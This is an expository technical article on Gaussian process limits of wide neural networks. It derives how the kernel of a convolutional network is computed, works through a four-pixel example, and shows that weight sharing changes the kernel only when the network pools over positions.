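# Convolutional neural network Gaussian processes: how weight sharing changes the kernel compared with fully connected networks

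## What is a neural network Gaussian process, and what does a convolutional network add?

A neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) is the probability distribution over functions that a neural network with random weights approaches as its layers grow wider. A single formula, the covariance function or kernel, specifies this distribution by giving the covariance between the network's outputs on any two inputs. Researchers first derived such limits for fully connected networks, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, instead apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) derived the limit for convolutional networks in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels Are Gaussian Processes*. They found that sharing weights across positions leaves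 the kernel unchanged unless the network also pools, or averages over positions.

### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables $f(x)$, one for each possible input $x$, such that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The mean $E[f(x)]$ and the kernel $k(x,x')$, which is the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, specify the process (Williams, *Computing with Infinite Networks*). The processes in this field nearly always have mean zero, so the kernel alone specifies them. One draw from the process is a whole function. If $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have a high covariance relative to their variances, they take similar values in a typical draw. If their covariance is zero, they are independent. The kernel must give a positive semidefinite covariance matrix for any finite set of inputs, since otherwise some weighted sum of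 function values would have a negative variance.

In Bayesian inference, a Gaussian process serves as a prior over functions, describing which functions are plausible before any data arrive. Neural network practitioners usually put their prior on the weights instead. Williams shows that this prior affects predictions only through the distribution it induces on function values, so one can drop the weights and work with the functions directly.

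Suppose there are $n$ training inputs $x_i$ with targets $t_i$, and each target equals $f(x_i)$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$, and $k_*$ the vector of covariances between a new input $x_*$ and the training inputs. The posterior distribution of $f(x_*)$ is then Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1} t, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

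With a single noise-free training point, if the training and test outputs each have prior variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the posterior mean at the test point is 0.8 times the observed target and the variance falls from 1 to 0.36. If the covariance is zero, the observation doesn't change the prediction. The targets affect the posterior mean but not the variance. Computing an exact solution for $n$ training points takes time that grows as $n^3$.

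Classification does not fit these formulas directly, because a class label is not a real number with Gaussian noise. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, therefore treat classification as regression on class labels. Each image has ten targets, 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the others, so the targets sum to zero. The predicted class is the one with the largest posterior mean. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this is less principled than modelling class probabilities, but it keeps the inference exact and allows a direct comparison with networks trained on squared error. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

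### Neal's argument for one hidden layer

Radford Neal, of the University of Toronto, connected these processes to neural networks in 1994. Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\, h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \phi(c_j + u_j \cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinearity. Draw every weight and bias independently with mean zero, giving the output weights $v_j$ variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ and the output bias $b$ a Gaussian distribution of variance $\sigma_b^2$.

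Fix an input $x$. Each hidden unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights, so the terms $v_j h_j(x)$ are independent random numbers with the same distribution, and by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as $N$ grows. Now fix several inputs at once. Each hidden unit contributes a random vector, with one entry per input, and these vectors are again independent between units. The multivariate version of the theorem makes the outputs jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. For the covariance, the products of different output weights average to zero, and what remains is

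$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, E[h(x)h(x')].$$

The factor $1/N$ in the weight variance keeps this finite. Neal (2012) gives the same rule in terms of standard deviations in the lecture notes *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*. The output weights must shrink by the square root of the number of hidden units, or the scale of the function will grow as hidden units are added.

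A network with ten outputs has ten such sums built on the same hidden units. The outputs are still independent in the limit, because they are jointly Gaussian and the covariance between any two of them is zero.

Neal showed that the limit exists but did not evaluate the expectation. Williams derived closed forms for two nonlinearities, a Gaussian bump and the error function, an S-shaped curve close to the hyperbolic tangent. Williams also pointed out that the variances must be fixed numbers. If the output weights share a random variance, the terms of the sum are no longer independent and the theorem no longer applies. The discrepancy between a finite network and the limit should shrink as $N^{-1/2}$. In Williams's experiments with one input and S-shaped units, a finite network generally needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the limiting process, though ten were enough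 on some samples.

### Deep fully connected networks

Lee and colleagues extended the argument to many layers by induction. If the units of one layer are already independent draws from a Gaussian process, each unit of the next layer is again a bias plus a sum of independent, identically distributed terms, and Neal's reasoning applies a second time. For inputs with $d$ coordinates the kernel starts as

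$$K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \frac{x\cdot x'}{d}$$

and each further layer transforms it by

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, E[\phi(u)\phi(v)],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $K^{l-1}(x,x)$ and $K^{l-1}(x',x')$, and covariance $K^{l-1}(x,x')$. Those three numbers are all that a layer passes on about a pair of inputs. (Lee and colleagues widen the layers one after another; later theorems let them grow together.)

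For the most common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\phi(u)=\max(u,0)$, the expectation has a closed form:

$$E[\phi(u)\phi(v)] = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{K^{l-1}(x,x)\,K^{l-1}(x',x')}\,\bigl(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\bigr), \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{K^{l-1}(x,x')}{\sqrt{K^{l-1}(x,x)\,K^{l-1}(x',x')}} .$$

The formula dates from 2009, when Cho and Saul were looking for kernels that would give support vector machines, which are non-neural classifiers, some of the properties of a deep network (*Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*). Their "arc-cosine kernel" is defined with an extra factor of two, so the expectation above is half of it, as *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) shows. Setting $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$ cancels the half, so the variance $K^l(x,x)$ stays the same from layer to layer.

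With those settings, two inputs at right angles, each with $K^0(x,x)=1$, have a correlation of 0 at the start, $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ after one ReLU layer and about 0.49 after two, and it keeps rising towards 1 as layers are added. Lee and colleagues note that this happens to ReLU kernels for every choice of the two variances, so a very deep kernel barely distinguishes one input from another.

The recursion uses the inputs only through the dot products $x\cdot x$, $x'\cdot x'$ and $x\cdot x'$, so the fully connected kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Shuffling the pixels of every training and test image in the same way leaves these dot products unchanged, and therefore the kernel and all the predictions, even though a person could no longer recognise the pictures. The fully connected prior thus contains no information about which pixels are neighbours.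 Still, with 45,000 training images, the best such kernel of Lee and colleagues classified 55.7 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

### The neural tangent kernel

Practitioners rarely do Bayesian inference over the weights of a network. They train it by gradient descent, and for that a different kernel applies. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, define the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as

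$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p},$$

a sum over all the network's parameters $\theta_p$, which measures how far a small gradient step on the example $x'$ moves the output at $x$. In a finite network it starts out random and changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved, for smooth nonlinearities, that in the infinite-width limit it converges to a fixed function and stays there throughout training, so gradient descent on squared error becomes regression with a fixed kernel. Under their scaling of the weights the limit obeys $\Theta^l = K^l + \Theta^{l-1}\dot K^l$, starting from $\Theta^0=K^0$. Here $K^l$ is the NNGP kernel from above, and $\dot K^l$ is $\sigma_w^2$ times the expectation of $\phi'(u)\phi'(v)$, which for ReLU equals $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$. The term $K^l$ comes from training the last layer and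 the other term from training the layers beneath it. Freeze the lower layers at their random values and only $K^l$ is left. The NNGP kernel therefore describes Bayesian inference over all the weights, or gradient descent on the last layer alone, while the NTK describes gradient descent on every layer.

### What a convolutional network adds

A convolutional layer keeps track of where things are. Its units form channels, or feature maps, each an array with one number per position. Every output channel has a filter, a small array of weights, often 3 × 3 across all the input channels, and the layer applies that filter at every position. For a one-dimensional input, in the notation of Novak and colleagues with $a$ for position,

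$$z_{i,a}(x) = b_i + \sum_{j}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} \omega_{ij,\beta}\; y_{j,a+\beta}(x),$$

where $y_j$ is input channel $j$, $z_i$ is output channel $i$ before the nonlinearity, and $\beta$ runs over the $2k+1$ places in the filter. The weight $\omega_{ij,\beta}$ has no index $a$. That absence is weight sharing. A locally connected network has the same connections but a separate set of weights at each position, so its weights do carry the index.

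Padding determines how the layer handles the border, where part of the filter extends past the edge of the input. The layer can fill the missing positions with zeros or with values from the opposite side (circular padding). Without padding, the filter stays inside the input and the output map shrinks. Stride is the number of positions the filter moves between applications, so a stride of two roughly halves the map along each side.

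Novak and colleagues illustrate their set-up with a small classifier for 8 × 8 images with three colour channels. It has two convolutional layers of 12 channels each, with 3 × 3 filters, stride one and no padding, so the maps shrink from 8 × 8 to 6 × 6 and then 4 × 4. Ignoring biases, the first layer has 3 × 9 × 12 = 324 weights, shared across all 36 output positions. With the same input and output sizes, a locally connected layer, which uses separate weights at each position, would need 11,664, and a fully connected layer would need 82,944.

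There are two common ways to turn the last maps into ten class scores. Flattening puts all 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 numbers into one vector and feeds it to a dense output layer, which has a separate weight for every channel at every position. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean over positions, which leaves 12 numbers for the output layer.

In a strip of six pixels with its ends joined (circular padding) and only the third pixel lit, the input is 0 0 1 0 0 0. A filter with weights 1, 2, 3 turns this into the feature map 0 3 2 1 0 0. Moving the lit pixel one place to the right changes the map to 0 0 3 2 1 0. Convolution is therefore equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the feature maps by the same amount. Both maps have an average of 1, so a network that averages over all positions (global average pooling) gives the same output for both strips, which is called invariance.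 A network that flattens the map instead multiplies the second and third positions by unrelated weights, so its output will generally change. In a locally connected network, even the pattern in the map changes, because the shifted pixel is multiplied by different weights.

The two strips have a dot product of zero, so a fully connected kernel gives them the same covariance as any other two strips with one lit pixel each, whether the pixels are one place apart or three.

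For a convolutional network, infinite width means infinitely many channels, while the image and the filters keep their size. Neal's argument still applies, with channels in place of hidden units, because different channels have independent filters. Positions within a channel can be correlated, because they all use the same filter and neighbouring positions receive overlapping patches of the image. Describing a layer therefore requires more than one number per pair of inputs. The limit needs a position-pair covariance, which is the covariance between a feature map at position $a$ on input $x$ and the same map at position $a'$ on input $x'$.

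## How is the kernel of a convolutional network computed?

As in the fully connected case, a recursion over layers computes the kernel, but each layer now passes on an array for every pair of inputs, with one entry for each pair of positions. Novak and colleagues derived the recursion, and Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018) derived it independently in *Deep Convolutional Networks as Shallow Gaussian Processes*. A convolution averages entries of the array, a nonlinearity transforms them one at a time, and the output layer reduces them to the single number $k(x,x')$. The algebra is simplest for one-dimensional inputs with $d$ positions and circular padding. For images, each position becomes a pair of coordinates and $d$ is the height times the width.

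### The convolution step

Let $Q^l_{a,a'}(x,x')$ be the average, over the $n$ channels that enter layer $l$, of the value at position $a$ on input $x$ times the value at position $a'$ on input $x'$:

$$Q^l_{a,a'}(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_{j,a}(x)\, y_{j,a'}(x').$$

At the input ($l=0$), the channels are the image's colours, so $Q^0_{a,a'}$ is one third of the dot product of two pixels' colour values and is not random. Layer $l$ then applies its filters to produce feature maps. $K^l_{a,a'}(x,x')$ is the covariance of these maps, before the nonlinearity, between position $a$ in image $x$ and position $a'$ in image $x'$.

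As before, all weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and a bias has variance $\sigma_b^2$. The weight at offset $\beta$ has variance $v_\beta\sigma_w^2/n$, where the fractions $v_\beta$ add up to one over the filter. Usually they are equal, so $v_\beta = 1/(2k+1)$ for a filter with $2k+1$ places. Multiplying out the product of two outputs from the same channel gives

$$E[z_{i,a}(x)\,z_{i,a'}(x')] = \sigma_b^2 + \sum_{j,j'}\sum_{\beta,\beta'} E[\omega_{ij,\beta}\,\omega_{ij',\beta'}]\; y_{j,a+\beta}(x)\,y_{j',a'+\beta'}(x').$$

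Two different weights are independent with mean zero, so their product averages to zero. Only the terms with $j=j'$ and $\beta=\beta'$ survive, each with the factor $v_\beta\sigma_w^2/n$, and the sum over channels turns into $Q^l$:

$$K^l_{a,a'}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k} v_\beta\, Q^l_{a+\beta,\,a'+\beta}(x,x').$$

Novak and colleagues write this map as $K^l = \mathcal{A}(Q^l)$. The same $\beta$ appears in both indices because the layer applies one filter at both positions. The pixels to the left of $a$ and $a'$ are multiplied by the same weight, so their product contributes to the kernel. The product of the pixel to the left of $a$ and the pixel to the right of $a'$ does not, because their weights are different. The formula multiplies the values at matching positions in the patch around $a$ in one input and the patch around $a'$ in the other, then averages the products.

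Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reach the same rule for equal positions by writing the convolution as a matrix. Each row corresponds to one output position and contains the filter weights in the columns of that position's patch, with zeros elsewhere. The weights within a row are independent, so the double sum over the patch reduces to a single sum. *Tensor Programs I* (2019) instead writes the convolution as a sum of dense matrix products, with one random matrix for each filter position.

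These works use slightly different conventions, which matters when copying a formula. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues divide the weight variance by the number of channels but not by the filter size, so for 3 × 3 filters a given $\sigma_w^2$ in their notation corresponds to nine times that value in the formula above. Their printed ReLU expectation is also twice the correct one, which has the same effect as doubling $\sigma_w^2$ after the first layer. In a ReLU network without biases, both differences only multiply the whole kernel by a constant, which does not change the predictions of noise-free regression because it cancels between $k_*$ and $K^{-1}$.

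### The nonlinearity, and further layers

For the first convolution the covariance formula is exact with any number of channels, since each output is a fixed linear combination of Gaussian weights. The infinite-width limit comes in at the nonlinearity. The activations $\phi(z_{i,a}(x))$ in different channels are independent draws from the same distribution, so as the number of channels grows, the average of their products approaches its expected value by the law of large numbers:

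$$Q^{l+1}_{a,a'}(x,x') = E[\phi(u)\phi(v)], \qquad \begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \begin{pmatrix} K^l_{a,a}(x,x) & K^l_{a,a'}(x,x') \\ K^l_{a,a'}(x,x') & K^l_{a',a'}(x',x')\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

Each entry again depends only on two variances and a covariance, and for ReLU the closed form from the fully connected case applies to them. (Strictly, $Q^{l+1}$ is an average product and not a covariance, because ReLU outputs have a positive mean.)

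Given the values entering the next layer, its maps are again linear combinations of Gaussian weights, and their covariance depends on those values only through $Q^{l+1}$. Once $Q^{l+1}$ has converged to a fixed array, the maps are Gaussian without conditioning, and the same two steps apply again. For a network with $L$ convolutional layers, the computation is therefore the chain $Q^0 \to K^0 \to Q^1 \to K^1 \to \dots \to Q^L$. A fully connected network is the special case with one position, a filter of size one, and every pixel treated as a channel.

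After $L$ layers with filters of size three, the value at position $a$ depends on a patch of $2L+1$ neighbouring pixels, so $Q^L_{a,a'}(x,x')$ compares a patch of $x$ with a patch of the same size in $x'$. The fractions $v_\beta$ control how quickly the positions mix. If the centre of the filter has all the variance, $K^l_{a,a'}$ depends only on $Q^l_{a,a'}$, so neighbouring positions never mix. Novak and colleagues use equal fractions in their experiments and suggest that unequal ones would suit extremely deep networks better.

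### From feature maps to an output

Three common output layers turn $Q^L$ into a kernel in three ways. If the network flattens its last maps, each weight of the dense output layer has variance $\sigma_w^2/(nd)$. Weights at different positions are independent, so products across positions average to zero, which leaves the flattened kernel

$$k_{\text{flat}}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\sum_{a} Q^L_{a,a}(x,x').$$

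With global average pooling, one weight of variance $\sigma_w^2/n$ multiplies the mean of a whole channel. The product of two such means contains every pair of positions, and the result is the pooled kernel

$$k_{\text{pool}}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{d^2}\sum_{a,a'} Q^L_{a,a'}(x,x').$$

A network can also read a single position $a$, usually the centre of the image, and ignore the rest of the map:

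$$k_{a}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, Q^L_{a,a}(x,x').$$

Pooling and reading one position are both special cases of weighting the positions by fixed numbers $h_a$, which gives the covariance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\sum_{a,a'}h_a h_{a'}Q^L_{a,a'}$. Flattening instead uses random weights at each position, and its kernel is the average of the one-position kernels over all $d$ positions.

The flattened sum contains only the $d$ terms that compare the same position in both images, while the pooled sum contains all $d^2$ pairs of positions. On a 32 × 32 map, 1,023 of every 1,024 terms in the pooled kernel therefore compare different positions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the convolutional Gaussian process of van der Wilk and colleagues (2017), whose kernel compares all pairs of patches. Their own kernels, which have a dense output layer, compare only corresponding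 patches.

Novak and colleagues compared the readouts using 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 4,000 validation images. Reading the centre position gave lower accuracy than flattening, and they conjectured that the kernel overfits to features in the middle of the image. The gap narrowed in very deep networks, where information from the whole image has spread to every position.

### A worked example with four pixels

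The two example inputs, $x=(1,0,0,0)$ and its shift $x'=(0,1,0,0)$, each have four pixels and one channel. The network has one convolutional layer with filters of size three and circular padding, followed by a ReLU and an output layer, with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$.

The input products are computed directly from the pixels. $Q^0(x,x')$ has a 1 in row 1, column 2 and zeros everywhere else, because the lit pixel is the first in $x$ and the second in $x'$. $Q^0(x,x)$ has its only 1 at $(1,1)$, and $Q^0(x',x')$ has its only 1 at $(2,2)$.

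With $v_\beta=1/3$, the convolution gives

$$K^0_{a,a'} = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(Q^0_{a-1,a'-1}+Q^0_{a,a'}+Q^0_{a+1,a'+1}\right),$$

which spreads each 1 to its two neighbours along the diagonal. The entry at $(1,2)$ also reaches $(2,3)$ in one direction and, by wrapping round, $(4,1)$ in the other:

$$K^0(x,x') = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac23 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac23 & 0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ \tfrac23 & 0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

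In the same way, the feature map of $x$ has variance $\tfrac23$ at positions 4, 1 and 2, whose patches contain the lit pixel, and zero at position 3. The map of $x'$ has variance $\tfrac23$ at positions 1, 2 and 3, and zero at position 4. For a single input, the covariances between different positions are zero.

The ReLU formula now applies to each entry separately. Where either variance is zero, the map is zero at that position and so is the expected product. Where both variances and the covariance equal $\tfrac23$, the two values are identical and the expectation is half the variance, $\tfrac13$. Where both variances are $\tfrac23$ and the covariance is zero, the angle $\theta$ is $\pi/2$, and the formula gives $\tfrac23/(2\pi) = 1/(3\pi)\approx 0.106$. Writing $c$ for this last number,

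$$Q^1(x,x') = \begin{pmatrix} c & \tfrac13 & c & 0\\ c & c & \tfrac13 & 0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ \tfrac13 & c & c & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^1(x,x) = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac13 & c & 0 & c\\ c & \tfrac13 & 0 & c\\ 0&0&0&0\\ c & c & 0 & \tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The flattened kernel uses the diagonals. For the two different inputs, the diagonal sum is $2c$, so $k_{\text{flat}}(x,x') = \tfrac24\cdot 2c = c \approx 0.106$. For $x$ with itself, the sum is 1, so $k_{\text{flat}}(x,x)=0.5$, and by symmetry $k_{\text{flat}}(x',x')=0.5$. The normalised similarity, which is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, is therefore $0.106/0.5 = 2/(3\pi)\approx 0.212$.

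To compute the pooled kernel, we sum all sixteen entries of each matrix and multiply by $\sigma_w^2/d^2=\tfrac{2}{16}$. Both matrices contain $\tfrac13$ three times and $c$ six times, so both sums equal $1+6c\approx 1.637$ and both kernel values are about 0.205. The kernel of $x'$ with itself has the same value, so the similarity is exactly 1.

The inputs have no lit pixel in common, so they are orthogonal. In a fully connected network with one hidden ReLU layer, any two orthogonal inputs have similarity $1/\pi\approx 0.318$. Here the variance is $2\cdot\tfrac14=0.5$ and the covariance is about 0.159.

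| Kernel | $k(x,x)$ | $k(x,x')$ | Similarity, one hidden layer | Similarity, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.500 | 0.159 | 0.318 | 0.494 |
| Flattened | 0.500 | 0.106 | 0.212 | 0.429 |
| Pooled | 0.205 | 0.205 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we observe, without noise, that the function equals 1 at $x$. With one hidden layer, the three processes then predict 0.318, 0.212 and 1 at the shifted input. The last prediction, from the pooled kernel, has zero variance because every function in that prior takes the same value on both inputs.

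The flattened convolutional kernel gives the two inputs a lower similarity than the fully connected kernel does because their feature maps only partly overlap. At positions 1 and 2, both maps are active and the similarity is $1/\pi$, the fully connected value. At positions 3 and 4, only one of the two maps is active, so those positions add to the variances but not to the covariance. Each map is active at three positions and shares two of them with the other map, so the flattened similarity is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac1\pi \approx 0.212$. On a longer strip, the overlap depends on the distance between the lit pixels. With six pixels and the same network, the flattened similarity is 0.212 for lit pixels one place apart, 0.106 for two places and zero for three, while the fully connected kernel gives 0.318 at every distance.

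A second convolutional layer repeats the two steps. The diagonal of $Q^1(x,x')$ is $(c,c,0,0)$, and the convolution replaces each entry with $\tfrac23$ of the sum of itself and its two neighbours, giving covariances of about $(0.141, 0.141, 0.071, 0.071)$. The variances of the map of $x$ become $(\tfrac23,\tfrac49,\tfrac49,\tfrac49)$ and those of $x'$ become $(\tfrac49,\tfrac23,\tfrac49,\tfrac49)$, so every position now has nonzero variance. The ReLU formula then gives products of about $(0.125, 0.125, 0.089, 0.089)$, and half their sum is $k_{\text{flat}}(x,x')\approx 0.214$. The variance is still 0.5, so the similarity has risen from 0.212 to 0.429.

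### Padding, stride, pooling between layers and skip connections

Zero padding changes the convolution step at the borders, where terms of the sum that fall outside the input are set to zero. In an image with 3 × 3 filters, a corner position keeps four of the nine terms and an edge position keeps six, so with equal pixel values and no bias, the variance in a corner is less than half of that in the middle. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) defines its convolutional kernels with this kind of padding. Zero padding also breaks the exact invariance in the four-pixel example. The lit pixel of $x$ is at the end of the strip, so only two positions of its map are active, compared with three for $x'$, and the pooled similarity falls from 1 to about 0.91.

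Many other operations replace a feature map $z$ by $Bz$, where $B$ is a fixed matrix with one row for each new position and one column for each old one. A fixed linear map of a Gaussian vector is still Gaussian, and its covariance follows directly:

$$K_{\text{new}}(x,x') = B\,K(x,x')\,B^\top.$$

For a convolution with stride $s$, the matrix $B$ keeps every $s$-th position, so the new entry at $(p,p')$ is the old entry at $(sp,sp')$. For a convolution without padding, $B$ deletes the border positions of a circularly padded map. For average pooling over windows of $w$ positions, each row of $B$ contains $1/w$ at the positions of one window, so the new entry at $(p,p')$ is the mean of the $w^2$ old entries that pair a position in window $p$ with a position in window $p'$. The next nonlinearity acts on $BKB^\top$ in place of $K$. If the pooling comes after the nonlinearity, as in the global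 pooling readout, $Q$ becomes $BQB^\top$.

The choice of padding can also affect accuracy. In the small CIFAR-10 comparison, Novak and colleagues rescaled the images to 31 × 31 pixels. Without padding, each 3 × 3 convolution removes two rows and two columns, so after 15 layers only one position remains and the flattened kernel is the same as the centre-position kernel. Zero padding, which keeps the map at full size, gave better accuracy as depth increased.

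Max pooling takes the largest value in a window, which is not a linear operation, so it cannot be written as a matrix. Novak and colleagues point out that the Gaussian limit still exists because different channels remain independent, but that computing its covariance may take considerable effort.

Residual networks add skip connections, which carry an earlier feature map past one or more layers and add it to a later one. If the map at layer $l$ is the convolution's output plus the map from $s$ layers earlier, the kernel rule of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues becomes

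$$K^l_{a,a'} = K^{l-s}_{a,a'} + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\sum_\beta v_\beta\, Q^l_{a+\beta,a'+\beta}.$$

At a skip connection, the covariances of the skipped map and the convolutional branch add. Their cross terms are zero because the filters of layer $l$ have mean zero and are independent of the earlier layers. When a stride makes the two maps different sizes, residual networks usually pass the skipped map through its own strided convolution, and the covariances of the two branches still add.

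### The tangent version

The neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent on all layers, needs a second array that runs alongside the first. Arora and colleagues derived its convolutional form for ReLU networks. Let $\dot Q^l_{a,a'}$ be the expectation of $\phi'(u)\phi'(v)$ over the same pair of Gaussian variables that defines $Q^l_{a,a'}$. Starting from $\Theta^0=K^0$, and with the scaling of weights and biases used for the fully connected tangent kernel, each convolutional layer gives

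$$\Theta^l_{a,a'} = K^l_{a,a'} + \sigma_w^2\sum_\beta v_\beta\,\dot Q^l_{a+\beta,a'+\beta}\,\Theta^{l-1}_{a+\beta,a'+\beta}.$$

The recursion for the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ is the fully connected rule with an average over matching offsets. For a flattened network, the output layer adds $\frac{\sigma_w^2}{d}\sum_a \dot Q^L_{a,a}\Theta^{L-1}_{a,a}$ to $k_{\text{flat}}$. For a pooled network, it adds the corresponding double sum, divided by $d^2$, to $k_{\text{pool}}$. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) lists the rules for both the Gaussian process kernel and the tangent kernel for most standard layers, so a program can build both kernels from a description of the network.

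In the four-pixel example, $\Theta^0_{a,a}(x,x')$ is zero at every position, so the new term adds nothing to the flattened covariance but adds 0.5 to each variance. This halves the flattened similarity to 0.106. The fully connected similarity also halves, to 0.159. The pooled similarity remains exactly 1 because the new term is the same for $x$ with $x'$ as for either input with itself.

### Why flattening needs $d$ numbers per image pair and pooling needs $d^2$

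The full array has $d^2$ entries for each pair of images. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 positions, so each layer has 1,048,576 entries for each of more than a billion pairs of training images.

The flattened kernel avoids most of this work because its output formula uses only $Q^L_{a,a}$, where both positions are the same. By the nonlinearity rule, that entry depends on $K^{L-1}_{a,a}$ for the two images together and for each image with itself. By the convolution rule, those entries depend on $Q^{L-1}_{a+\beta,a+\beta}$, where the two positions are again equal. The same holds at every layer down to the pixels, so $d$ entries per pair of images are enough, or 1,024 for CIFAR-10. The feature maps have strong correlations between different positions, as Garriga-Alonso and colleagues stress, but these correlations do not affect the output kernel. The equal-position formulas also never multiply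 weights from two different positions, so a locally connected network has the same flattened kernel.

Those $d$ entries form a small image. A program multiplies the two photographs pixel by pixel, adds up the colours, blurs the result with a 3 × 3 averaging filter, and applies the ReLU formula at each position. It repeats the last two steps until the last layer. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that computing one kernel entry takes about as much computation as running the original network once with a single filter per layer.

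With circular padding and stride one, the convolution step combines only entries with the same displacement $a'-a$, so the array splits into $d$ bands of $d$ entries each. The flattened kernel uses only the band with displacement zero, while the pooled kernel uses all $d$ bands. In Novak and colleagues' small classifier for 8 × 8 images, the flattened kernel requires 64, 36 and 16 entries at successive stages, compared with 4,096, 1,296 and 256 for the pooled kernel.

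Strides and skip connections preserve the saving, because the kernel still needs only covariances between the same position in both inputs. Average pooling between layers reduces the saving even if the network flattens at the end, because the covariance at one pooled position depends on all pairs of positions within the window. In one dimension with windows of two positions, one pooling layer requires covariances between positions up to one place apart in the map beneath it, and two such layers require them up to three places apart in the map beneath the lower one. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues based one of their kernels on a 32-layer residual network that normally ends in average pooling, but they replaced the pooling with a dense layer to keep the faster calculation.

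Novak and colleagues considered it impractical to compute kernels with pooling exactly, so they estimated them by sampling. They drew $M$ random networks with $n$ channels each and averaged the products of their activations, which avoids storing an entry for every pair of positions. The variance of the estimate falls as $1/(Mn)$. A finite $n$ also biases the estimate, but in their tests the bias was small compared with the variance. The estimate converged more slowly for networks with shared weights, which contain fewer independent random numbers. Accuracy dropped sharply when the number of samples was close to the rank of the estimated matrix, because the matrix was then hard to invert reliably.

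Arora and colleagues object that sampling from networks of practical size can make a kernel noticeably worse. They approximated tangent kernels with the gradients of random 128-channel networks and tested them on telling aeroplanes from cars, and the approximation could lower accuracy by five percentage points. Their exact algorithm still computes all $d^2$ entries, so its running time is quadratic in the number of pixels and linear in depth. They nevertheless used an efficient GPU implementation to compute exact pooled tangent kernels for all of CIFAR-10, for networks with up to 20 convolutional layers.

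## Does sharing weights across positions change the prior?

With infinitely many channels, sharing weights across positions does not change the prior if the network flattens its last feature maps. Novak and colleagues prove that the convolutional network then has the same kernel as a locally connected network, which has separate filters and biases at every position.

### Why the flattened kernel is the same without sharing

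The proof uses induction over layers to show that both networks have the same equal-position entries $Q^l_{a,a}(x,x')$ for every position $a$ and every pair of images, including an image paired with itself. This holds at the input because $Q^0$ depends only on the pixels.

Suppose the claim holds at layer $l$. In the locally connected network, the covariance between the value at position $a$ on image $x$ and the value at position $a'$ on image $x'$, before the nonlinearity, is

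$$K^{l}_{a,a'}(x,x') = \begin{cases} \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\sum_\beta v_\beta\, Q^l_{a+\beta,a+\beta}(x,x') & \text{if } a=a',\\ 0 & \text{if } a\neq a'.\end{cases}$$

The first line is also the convolutional formula for $a=a'$. At each position, each network applies the same filter to both images. The networks differ only in whether different positions share a filter, which affects only the entries with $a\neq a'$. After the nonlinearity, $Q^{l+1}_{a,a}(x,x')$ is a function of $K^l_{a,a}(x,x)$, $K^l_{a,a}(x,x')$ and $K^l_{a,a}(x',x')$, which are the same in both networks, so the claim holds at layer $l+1$.

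The flattened kernel averages $Q^L_{a,a}$ over positions, so it is the same for both networks. They therefore have the same prior, and the same posterior on any data set. The proof also covers a network that reads out a single position, but it fails with average pooling between layers, because the kernel then depends on the entries with $a\neq a'$.

The hidden layers of the two networks differ. In the four-pixel example, $Q^1_{1,2}(x,x')$ is $\tfrac13$ with shared filters and about 0.106 without them. The output kernel does not use this entry. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) attributes this to the last layer, which has separate weights for each position even in a convolutional network.

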